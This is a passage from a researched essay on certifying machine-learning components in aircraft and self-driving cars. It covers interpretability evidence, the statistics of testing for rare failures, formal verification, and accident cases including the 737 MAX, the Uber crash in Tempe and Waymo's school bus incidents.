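The result is a list of the concepts that drive each score. An engineer could trace the requirement that the car obey traffic lights to the matching score, then to its concepts, and then to example scenes. When Motzkus and Bernhard suppressed concepts associated with bad driving, the benchmark scores for collisions, drivable area and traffic lights improved without retraining. This is stronger evidence than a map provides, because changing the suspected cause changed the behaviour.

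The list is an incomplete trace. It covers only the last stage of the network, so it doesn't explain how pixels become a concept such as "red light". It also leaves out concepts whose average effect is small, which can hide the rare, large effects that a safety assessor most needs to know about. For example, if the strongest concept changes the traffic-light score by 0.05 on average and the cut-off is a tenth of that, the list omits a concept that changes the score by 0.5 in one scene out of a thousand, because its average effect is only 0.0005.

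The nearest example in aviation is a network that finds the corners of a runway in a picture taken during the approach. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) propose a minimum condition in place of a full mechanistic explanation, which they consider out of reach for a deep network. The network must separate content, such as runway edges and markings, from style, such as haze and colour, and its output must depend mainly on content.

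They divided each picture into 256 patches. The network represents each patch with 384 numbers, which they broke down into a few directions, called atoms, from a set of 512. The pictures came from two simulators and two satellite sources. They counted an atom as content if its pattern of activity was the same for all four sources, and as style otherwise. The network's final stage has only about 1,500 parameters and is too simple for much hidden calculation. Almost all its weight fell on content atoms.

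This is evidence about what the network uses that an accuracy score could not have supplied. Its weak point is the definition of content. If a service road ran beside the runway in most pictures from all four sources, an atom for service roads would count as content, and the network could rely on service roads and still pass. Also, none of the sources is a camera on a real aircraft.

Valentin and colleagues also built a run-time monitor that rejects a picture when the network has found too few of the features it needs. The monitor uses 34 of the 512 atoms, and on an artificial test set it ranked a random acceptable picture above a random unacceptable one 96 per cent of the time. They present this as the first concrete piece of the evidence about internal representations that EASA's guidance calls for. The objectives they cite have human-factors labels, such as HF-01, so EASA may have been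 asking for something less literal than evidence about vectors inside a network.

It is also unclear whether a monitor needs information from inside the network. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested monitors that predict the failures of two driving models from the models' internal activations. These monitors predicted failures well, but adding internal information to a strong monitor that didn't already use it brought no clear improvement. The study covers two models and deliberately simple monitors, so other monitors may do better. Still, an applicant who offers an internal monitor as evidence should have to show that it outperforms one based on outputs.

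### How far full explanation has come

A reviewer would need a complete account of a network to object to a part that serves no requirement, and the largest research teams have moved away from seeking one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to methods that solve immediate problems. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but it now favours work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account has proved difficult to obtain, while partial tools have become useful. Anthropic's production monitors use some that translate a model's internal activity into text, though the team does not consider these reliable enough to be the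 main defence.

Both teams study language models, which are far larger than a runway detector, so a complete account of a small perception network may be easier to produce. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the field should not give up, and points to progress in finding simpler and more rigorously faithful circuits, which are groups of connected parts that carry out one task. One way to get such circuits is to train a network so that most of its connections are zero. This is encouraging for certification because the developers of an aircraft function choose how to train it. They could accept some loss of accuracy to get a network they can analyze part by part, though nobody has yet done this for a certified function.

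*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), another survey, examines whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and compares internal evidence with tests of behaviour. In certification the two work best together, because an internal finding suggests which images to test and the tests show whether the finding matters.

### Claims that an explanation can support

How much an explanation helps depends on the claim.

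| Claim | What an explanation can add | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The detector does not rely on zebra stripes | A measurement of how strongly stripes affect the score | Tests with the stripes edited out and with people away from crossings |
| The landing network relies mainly on runway features | Direct evidence from inside the network | The same result with real cameras |
| The monitor rejects pictures that the network cannot interpret | A way to build the monitor | Measured rates of missed and false alarms, and a comparison with simpler monitors |
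| The detector finds 99 per cent of pedestrians | Ideas for what to test | A representative test set |
| Nothing in the network causes unintended behaviour | Nothing conclusive without a complete account | Protection from the rest of the system |

Explanations are stronger evidence against a claim than for one. If engineers find that a detector responds to stripes and confirm it by editing pictures, the assessor has good reason to refuse approval. A hundred heat maps with all the red on pedestrians would not be good reason to grant it, because the maps may not reflect how the network works and the next picture may give a different result. EASA's position, which gives explanations a supporting role, therefore fits the evidence better than Rudin's or the FAA's. Rudin's objection applies fully to methods that imitate a network from outside, but less to experiments that change something inside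 it. The landing network shows that engineers can learn about a trained system from more than its inputs and outputs.

Any such evidence also belongs to one set of weights, so developers have to repeat the analysis after retraining, along with the tests.

Accident investigators could gain the most from explanations, because learning assurance records do not show why the network gave a wrong answer. If the aircraft recorded the input, an investigator can run the network on it again, use a saliency map or a list of concepts to choose possible causes, change each in turn, and see which change corrects the answer. The investigator then has to repeat the experiment on many other images to find out how far the fault extends.

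## Whether testing and proof can replace tracing

Explanations cannot show that a network has no unintended behaviour, so an applicant who cannot trace its weights to requirements has to test the model or prove properties of it. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, rely heavily on testing. They treat a runway detector as a closed box and argue that a certifier needs traceability only for the installed model and the test data. They consider tracing the training data good practice but think it may matter less for approval. People who would restrict machine learning reply that no feasible test can confirm the failure rates that matter most. Which side is right depends mainly on how rare failures must be.

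### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each hour, independently of other hours. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To claim with confidence 1 − α that the failure rate is below p, a team needs a run so long that a system failing at rate p would survive it with probability α at most:

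e^(−pn) ≤ α, so n ≥ ln(1/α) / p

At 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3, so a failure-free test has to last 3 divided by the failure rate. With one failure, the 3 becomes about 4.7. The rates below are the usual aviation limits, which Durand and colleagues list alongside the corresponding software levels.

| Worst effect | Permitted rate per flight hour | Usual software level | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one system running nonstop |
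|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

The permitted rates apply to failure conditions of a system, such as the loss of all pitch information, to which hardware, software and crew may all contribute. DO-178C assigns software a level of rigour rather than a failure rate, so nobody can infer from level A that a program fails once in a billion hours. DO-178C also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the explanation that existing methods did not give "results in which confidence can be placed". The industrial standard IEC 61508 is more favourable to statistics and highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating systems at SIL 4,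 although it acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is hard.

If an error in a learned model is enough to cause a catastrophic condition, such errors must still be at least as rare as the condition is allowed to be, whatever evidence the applicant offers. A limit of one failure per billion hours is not absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that 10⁻⁹ per hour leaves about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

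### Attempts to shorten the test

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, examines the obvious ways around these numbers, such as testing many copies at once. If a system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would have to run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

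Another approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would need to remove 23 bugs to meet the same flight requirement, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

Redundancy does not avoid the problem either. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If they actually fail together ten times in 100 million hours, engineers would need over a thousand years of testing to have a reasonable chance of noticing.

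Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month needs only 16 days of testing. A flight control system reads its inputs at least ten times a second, so its testing can't be shortened this way. But the exception helps explain why requirements set per landing or per taxi operation are easier to test than requirements set per hour. A limit of 10⁻⁴ failures per approach requires 30,000 failure-free approaches, which a simulator can supply.

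Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and has seen it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another s hours is

t / (t + s).

A thousand good hours therefore give even odds of another thousand, and about one chance in a thousand of another million.

Simulation has since made long tests much cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, but said that the doubt then lies in the test equipment and the oracle, which is whatever decides if each output was right. For a pedestrian detector, the oracle is usually a person's label. They also said that the limit on how dependable a system can be shown to be varies with the system and the evidence people can collect about it, rejecting a common reading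 of their work that no system can be shown to be better than 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵.

### A runway detector in a simulator

Durand and colleagues' example, a runway detector, shows how far simulation can help. They gave the detector level C and allowed it one failure in 10,000 approaches. The test set had 3,488 real pictures, but they came from only nine flights, and pictures from one flight share the same weather and much of the same scenery. Nine flights without a failure would support only the claim that fewer than about 28 per cent of flights go wrong.

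They therefore estimate the failure probability in simulation. An algorithm concentrates the simulations on the approaches that will reveal most about where the detector fails. It then fits a map of the failures and weights each part by how often aircraft will meet those conditions. In their demonstration, the map has two dimensions, the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway. They deliberately stopped after 33 rounds, when the estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, 58 times the limit, to show what an applicant could do next. One option was to use the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway.

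This method finds failures efficiently, and a restriction to short distances is a requirement that anyone can trace and check. The method provides weaker evidence that failures are absent. Drawing a map from so few points relies on the assumption that failures form regions in the conditions someone chose to vary. If fresh tar lines on the runway make the detector fail, it will fail at points marked as safe on the map.

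### What evidence from outside the test can add

Certifiers of conventional software never had to rely on tests alone. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer an explanation of why this works. Let q be the probability that the software contains no fault that could cause the failure in question, and f the probability of failure on each flight if it does contain one. Then

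probability of no failure in n flights = q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink as n grows. If reviews, tracing and the other DO-178C activities justify a q of 0.95, the chance of no failure is at least 95 per cent even over 100 million flights. Testing then only has to reduce concern about the remaining 5 per cent. It can do this in stages, with flight tests supporting confidence in a small fleet's first months of operation, and those months supporting confidence in the next. Rushby and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to find out what values of q certifiers can justify, and propose experiments to do so.

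If they are right, tracing and review are valuable because they raise q, the probability that the software is free of faults. A learned perception model has almost no chance of being fault-free, so they can do little to raise its q. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) says that driving software cannot be expected to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. If q is zero, a 95 per cent chance of no failure in 100 million flights requires f, the probability of failure per flight, to be below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which would again take an impossible amount of testing to show. This seems to me the strongest argument against replacing tracing with testing at the highest levels, because it holds even if the tests are trustworthy.

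Other evidence can also support a prior belief about a rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out how much driving such a belief saves. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, the classical formula gives 275 million miles without a fatality. Suppose instead that an assessor begins with confidence θ that the car meets a much stricter goal ε. To reach confidence c that the rate is below p, under the most pessimistic assumptions that fit this belief, the car must drive about

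n = ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − ε)

miles without a fatality. If ε is a hundredth of the human rate and θ is 0.9, this is 69 million miles. With θ at 0.1 it is 476 million, more than the classical figure.

The saving does not change the scale of the problem. The same 90 per cent belief applied to a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would still require about 750 million hours of testing. If θ were already 0.95, the formula would require no test miles, and the claim would rest entirely on the prior belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a belief could come from simple safety channels without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Much of the confidence would then come from the parts of the car that people can still trace.

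### Bounds on the gap between test and operation

Developers of learned models usually report an error rate on a set of examples, not a run without failures. The statistical guarantee that Vidot and colleagues describe, called a generalisation bound, limits how far that rate can be from the true one. One of the simplest versions states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ measured error + √[ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

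where n is the number of independent examples and N is the number of models among which those examples could have decided. With 10,000 examples and δ at 0.05, the allowance added to the measured error is as follows:

| Use of the examples | N | Allowance, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one finished model | 1 | 1.2 |
| Choosing the best of 100 finished models | 100 | 1.9 |
| Training 1,000 parameters of 8 bits each | 2^8,000 | 53 |
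| Training a million parameters of 8 bits each | 2^8,000,000 | 1,665 |

The second row quantifies the problem Cima and colleagues warn about when several models are scored on the test set. The bound in the last row is true but uninformative, because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. It cannot distinguish a good large network from one that has memorised its examples. More refined bounds replace N with other measures of the model's complexity to try to reduce the allowance.

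Even the first row is of little use for rare failures. A model with no errors on 10,000 test examples gets an allowance of 1.2 percentage points, but the failure-free formula already supports a rate below 0.03 per cent. To reduce the allowance to 10⁻⁵, a team would need 15 billion examples, whereas the failure-free formula would need 300,000 to support that rate. The bound is therefore most useful where the wider system can tolerate errors of a few per cent, as the taxiing aircraft's braking system could for single images.

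### What the MLEAP project found

EASA had a consortium test such methods on aviation problems in a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). The consortium consisted of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, which sells a formal verification tool. EASA's *MLEAP Final report*, from May 2024, covers speech recognition for air traffic control, detection of damage on aircraft surfaces, and ACAS Xu, the drone version of the collision avoidance system. The conclusions are the consortium's own, but EASA (2024) expects them to support its rulemaking and its work on the industry standard.

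Some bounds were precise enough for moderately sized networks to add confidence that performance on the test set would persist, but they were inconclusive for deep networks. The consortium also warned that better scores on some measures based on the size of the weights go with worse performance on new data.

The consortium also identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, but no tool it tried could isolate even some of them. Measuring completeness objectively would require knowing everything the system may encounter, which is itself in doubt. Completeness and representativeness also conflict, because developers have to add extra rare cases for the model to learn them, and the dataset then no longer matches the frequencies in operation.

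The consortium found that most robustness properties engineers can verify are local, meaning they hold near particular inputs. It recommended combining statistical tests with formal methods, and thought field trials and similar methods might be enough for low-criticality applications. Formal methods gave the strongest guarantees, but often over only a small part of the input space.

### What a proof about a network establishes

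Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a property holds for every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has tried. The two-unit network from earlier, max(0, x) − 2 × max(0, x − 1), is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose the property is that the output is never negative for x between 0 and 2. A verifier looks for a counterexample in each pattern of active units:

- For x from 0 to 1, unit 2 is off and the output is x, which is never negative.
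- For x from 1 to 2, both units are on and the output is x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x, which is never negative either.

There is no counterexample, so the property holds for infinitely many inputs. If the range extends to 5, the second formula gives −3 at x = 5, and the verifier returns that input as a fault.

A network with 300 units can have far too many patterns of active and inactive units to check one at a time. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear constraints. Reluplex leaves most units undecided and splits the problem into cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

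Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, each with 300 hidden units. The inputs were the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. One property was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, within stated distances, and moving towards the drone. They proved this for all 42 networks they checked, using a total of about eight hours of computing. They found a counterexample to another property, and some searches ran out of time.

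These proofs are stronger than any number of simulated encounters with the same networks, but they cover only the properties that someone chose. Proving that the advice is sensible at each moment, for example, does not prove that two aircraft will stay apart, because that also depends on how they move afterwards. The proof may also assume exact arithmetic, but the aircraft's computer rounds its results. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding can produce wrong answers inside a region that a verifier had declared safe.

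Faster methods give up some precision. The helicopter weight estimator's team used one that calculates a range of possible values for each unit instead of working through separate cases. In the small example, when x is between 0 and 2, unit 1 is between 0 and 2 and unit 2 is between 0 and 1, so the output is between −2 and 2. The property is true, but this calculation cannot prove it because it ignores that both units depend on the same x. Verifiers can recover precision by splitting the range or tracking such relationships, but this takes more time.

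### The size of the network and the size of the question

Researchers compare their neural network verification tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describe the two latest rounds. The organisers run every tool on standard cloud computers and compare how fast the tools are and how well they handle larger problems. Each problem consists of a network in one standard format and a property in another, so someone must write the property down before the contest begins.

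The limit of these tools depends on the range of inputs as well as the number of parameters. A wider range leaves more units undecided, which makes a proof harder. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each. The 2022 competition included an image classifier with 138 million, but its questions concerned small changes to the pixels of particular photographs. Success on those questions does not refute Durand and colleagues' 2023 judgement that formal verifiers were too slow, and limited to network types too simple, for real aerospace models such as their runway detector.

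The usual property for an image network is local robustness. For a picture x and a small number ε, it says that

if no pixel of x′ differs from x by more than ε, the network gives x′ and x the same answer.

This property, like Hu and colleagues' consistency requirement for frosted pictures, needs no definition of the object, and a poor network can satisfy it by being consistently wrong. Proofs for 10,000 test pictures cover only a small neighbourhood around each one, and the next picture from the road will almost certainly lie outside all of them. Some methods handle changes that people would recognise, such as changes in brightness, but Durand and colleagues note that these methods require altering the training or fully modelling how the image forms.

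Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof about conventional software concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that this description may not match the world. In 2011 they added that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

### When operation differs from the test

Both the failure-free formula and the generalisation bound assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 by day and one in 20 at night, and 2 per cent of the test pictures show night scenes. Its measured miss rate is about 0.2 per cent. If 20 per cent of the pedestrians in service appear at night, the rate rises to about 1.1 per cent, although the model has not changed.

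A team that recorded the lighting can correct for this by reweighting the results, but reweighting cannot account for a condition that the tests left out. If such a condition makes up one in every 10,000 hours of service and the system always fails in it, the overall rate is at least 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times the limit for a major failure. Even 300,000 failure-free test hours without that condition would be no evidence against this. A smaller mismatch can invalidate the claim when the permitted failure is rarer. Cima and colleagues therefore describe a fit between inputs in service and the distribution identified during development as an essential prerequisite for any performance guarantee.

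Assessors can apply some test evidence to new conditions, depending on how confident they are that the new conditions are no more dangerous. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a car has driven its 69 million miles in one city and moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further test miles. With 99 per cent confidence it needs about 19 million more, and with 80 per cent about 170 million. The same calculation applies to a retrained model that its developers believe is no worse than the old one, so frequent retraining adds a lot of testing for anyone who relies on test evidence.

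Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult scenarios fall from 14 to 9 per cent of the total, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse, but 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The number is this low because the method assumes the worst case that fits the assessor's beliefs.

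Operating records can also mislead. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned movement. If a log records only that the monitor failed, analysts cannot tell a needless intervention from a missed danger. The paper shows that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the analyst tries to be cautious. When the monitor brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to reconstruct it, usually with a simulation that may be wrong.

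### Which evidence is enough at which level

Testing can be enough at level D, which does not require code-level tracing. A few thousand hours of representative testing support the failure rate usually permitted for a minor failure. A generalisation bound on a separate test set can support a claim about average error, if the system tolerates errors of about that size.

At level C, testing can supply most of the evidence for certification if the applicant has a large fleet or a simulator checked against real operation. The applicant also needs firm limits on the operating conditions and a way to detect when the system leaves them. Without these, 300,000 hours of testing are evidence only about the simulator. The level C cap in the draft aviation standard is therefore close to the limit the arithmetic implies.

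Testing alone is not enough for a learned model at levels B and A. Proof can be enough for the step from specification to network if the specification is complete and the proof or exhaustive check covers the whole permitted range. The compressed collision avoidance tables come closest to meeting these conditions, but engineers still have to show by conventional means that the specification is safe and that the installed code matches the network. Camera-based perception does not meet the conditions because it has no complete specification.

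The other option at level B is to relax the model's failure limit. If a conventional monitor stops all but one in 1,000 of the model's dangerous errors, a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for the system becomes 10⁻⁴ for the model, which 30,000 failure-free hours can support. The factor of 1,000 also needs evidence, including evidence that the monitor does not tend to fail when the model does. For a catastrophic failure, the same monitor would give the model a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, which would require three million failure-free hours of testing.

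## What accidents and service records show

Anyone who would keep learned models out of the most critical functions assumes that understanding and tracing have made conventional software safe. Airliners have flown with software approved under DO-178 and its later editions since the 1980s. The software's safety record since then is good, but it shows little about the effect of tracing in particular.

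### Conventional software in service

No fatal airliner accident is widely attributed to certified software that failed to implement its requirements, though there have been close calls. In October 2008, a Qantas A330 pitched down twice off Western Australia, injuring at least 110 of its 303 passengers. Australian investigators found that a faulty unit had sent brief false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight control computers filtered out most false readings but mishandled two bursts 1.2 seconds apart. This was the only known dive with that cause in 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft. In 2005, a Malaysia Airlines 777 pitched up after its software began using an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. The developers had tested the software against its requirements, which did not cover that combination of failures.

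Much of this record comes from older editions of the standard. Holloway and Graydon recount that the 1992 edition was a complete rewrite and that DO-178C only updated it, so experience with the 1992 edition is still relevant.

It is harder to credit tracing with the result, because the same software also went through reviews, tests and a separate safety assessment, and it flew on aircraft with backup computers and trained pilots. No comparable fleet flew with untraced software. A US National Research Council committee reported in 2007 that analysts who re-examined certified software on the C-130J transport aircraft found safety-critical errors even at level A, and no clear difference between levels A and B. Both levels require full tracing, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of tracing itself. Patrick Rempel and Patrick Mäder provide more direct evidence. They studied 24 open-source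 projects, none of them aircraft software, and found fewer defects where trace links were more complete. But this may be because careful teams both keep more complete trace links and introduce fewer defects.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when code correctly implements a bad requirement. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep nose-up angles, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When an angle-of-attack sensor read high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, and it could act again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a sensor gave false high readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

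The software did what Boeing had specified on both flights. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as major, two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the false sensor reading and the other warnings that come with it. The separate safety process that DO-178C relies on had failed, and perfect requirement tracing would have led to the same code.

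The 737 MAX also had software that did not meet its requirements, the kind of fault that tracing and testing should catch but certification missed. Boeing had specified an alert on every aircraft for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors, but the display software showed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Boeing discovered this in 2017, after deliveries had begun, and decided the correction could wait. Indonesian investigators later listed the missing alert among the factors in the Lion Air crash.

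Four questions help to compare this case with failures of learned systems:

- Was there a requirement?
- Could investigators trace the failure to a cause?
- How did the maker justify the repair?
- What showed that the repair broke nothing else?

The requirement for MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX was wrong, and investigators could trace the system's behaviour to recorded decisions about its sensor input, repeated activation and hazard rating. Boeing rewrote the requirement so that MCAS compares both sensors, acts once per event, and never overpowers a pilot pulling back on the controls. The FAA reviewed a new safety assessment and tested the changes in simulators and in flight. During simulator tests in June 2019, FAA pilots found that a processor fault could also move the tail in a way that crews might not correct in time, so Boeing made the two flight control computers check each other. The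 FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, 20 months after grounding it.

### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists what the system took her for in the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
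|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

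The changing labels were so harmful because the software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It also treated unknown objects as stationary. Judging by the road widths the NTSB recorded, the woman walked roughly 30 feet during those 5.6 seconds, so a line through her successive positions would have led into the car's lane.

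When the system detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second because Uber worried about false alarms. After that delay, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision. A simple calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate hard braking would have been too late to avoid hitting her but would have roughly halved the 39 mph impact speed.

The design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. Uber knew that people did this, since it trained its safety drivers to expect it. According to the NTSB's final report, the test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. By the failure-free formula, that many passes without such a crash would support a rate below about 6 per 100,000 passes. But few of those passes can have included someone crossing in the dark with a bicycle, and a safety driver was there to intervene.

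Investigators traced most of the failure to rules that people had written, such as those for discarding positions and delaying braking. They did not explain why the software mislabelled the pedestrian, though the NTSB calls identifying objects challenging for any automated driving system. The *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the missing crosswalk, whereas the final report treats the wrong labels and the missing provision as separate problems. The final report is more convincing, because the software had a procedure for pedestrians away from crossings and would have used it if it had kept recognising her as a pedestrian.

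To justify the repair, Uber replayed the crash in simulation with newer software. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. It also kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and could predict that people might cross anywhere. The replay shows that the new software handled a scene its developers already knew about, but not how it would handle a different person on another road.

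The evidence that the repair broke nothing else was weaker. Uber had delayed braking to prevent false alarms, so removing the delay might have brought them back. Uber reported no increase, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, while the fatal test had been on a road with a 45 mph limit. Uber also put a second person in each car and switched Volvo's own emergency braking back on. In a British test that recreated the crash, a standard Volvo avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Volvo's braking was probably the best-supported part of the repair, because its value did not depend on fixing Uber's classifier.

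### The school buses

In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency reasoned that similar incidents had probably occurred, because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

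Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the problem to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. Waiting for children and keeping the road clear were both reasonable aims, but nothing gave waiting priority. Reviewers who checked each requirement separately could easily have missed the conflict, which appeared only after a change to a different part of the software.

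Waymo's repair made its cars give priority to waiting. The company installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after what it called "successful validation". The recall report does not describe the tests or state whether the August change involved retraining a model. Waymo released the repair in stages and monitored the fleet, which limits the harm if an update goes wrong. Monitoring had detected the first known case about a week after the faulty software reached most of the fleet. Few aircraft makers could gather evidence that quickly, but children at bus stops were exposed to the fault while Waymo gathered it.

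Waymo also defended its cars by comparing them with human drivers. In a statement to FOX 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*), it reported 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human benchmarks. Human drivers do commit many school bus violations, and Education Week (2026) cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million a year. But comparing their violation rate with Waymo's requires knowing how many stopped buses each group meets, and a low overall rate of pedestrian-injury crashes does not show that the school bus fault is gone.

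School officials in Austin soon reported that the repair had not stopped Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses. The Washington Times (2025) reports that they counted at least three incidents after the repair. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* lists five in November and one on 1 December, though some of these may have happened before every car had the new software.

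An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Rewriting the priority rule could not have prevented this. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

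According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the known incidents had happened after the repair. The inquiry will examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA keeps the incident total confidential, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to the Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

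Most of the incidents could have come after the repair even if it helped. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the repair. If NHTSA counted incidents until autumn 2026, the period after the repair included about nine months of school. At an unchanged rate, roughly four in five incidents would fall in that later period, even if the fleet did not grow. A small majority would therefore suggest that the repair helped, although it clearly did not end the behaviour.

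No authority had approved this software before use, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA therefore asked for much of the information a certifier would have wanted before the software was used. Waymo had to explain each decision that led to a possible violation, identify the failure mechanisms, and list every related design change since March 2020 with the reasons for it. NHTSA also asked for views of the car's perception and planning where video did not make its behaviour clear.

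### How much three cases can prove

A single case can disprove a general claim, and the 737 MAX disproved the claim that software is safe because it meets its requirements. The school bus cases show that a maker can name a plausible cause, correct it and still see the same behaviour.

Three cases cannot show how often such failures happen, or whether traced software is safer than learned software. Investigators choose cases because something went wrong, and these cases differ in much more than their use of machine learning. Neither car system had gone through independent certification, so the cases do not show whether learning assurance works either. The Tempe crash involved a development vehicle that was supposed to have an attentive driver.

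The causes that investigators name are also biased. In both car cases, they mostly named rules about how the software should use its predictions. The learned parts may have been less to blame, or investigators may have named the rules because people can read them. The unexplained labels in Tempe suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right.

### Why retraining reopens old evidence

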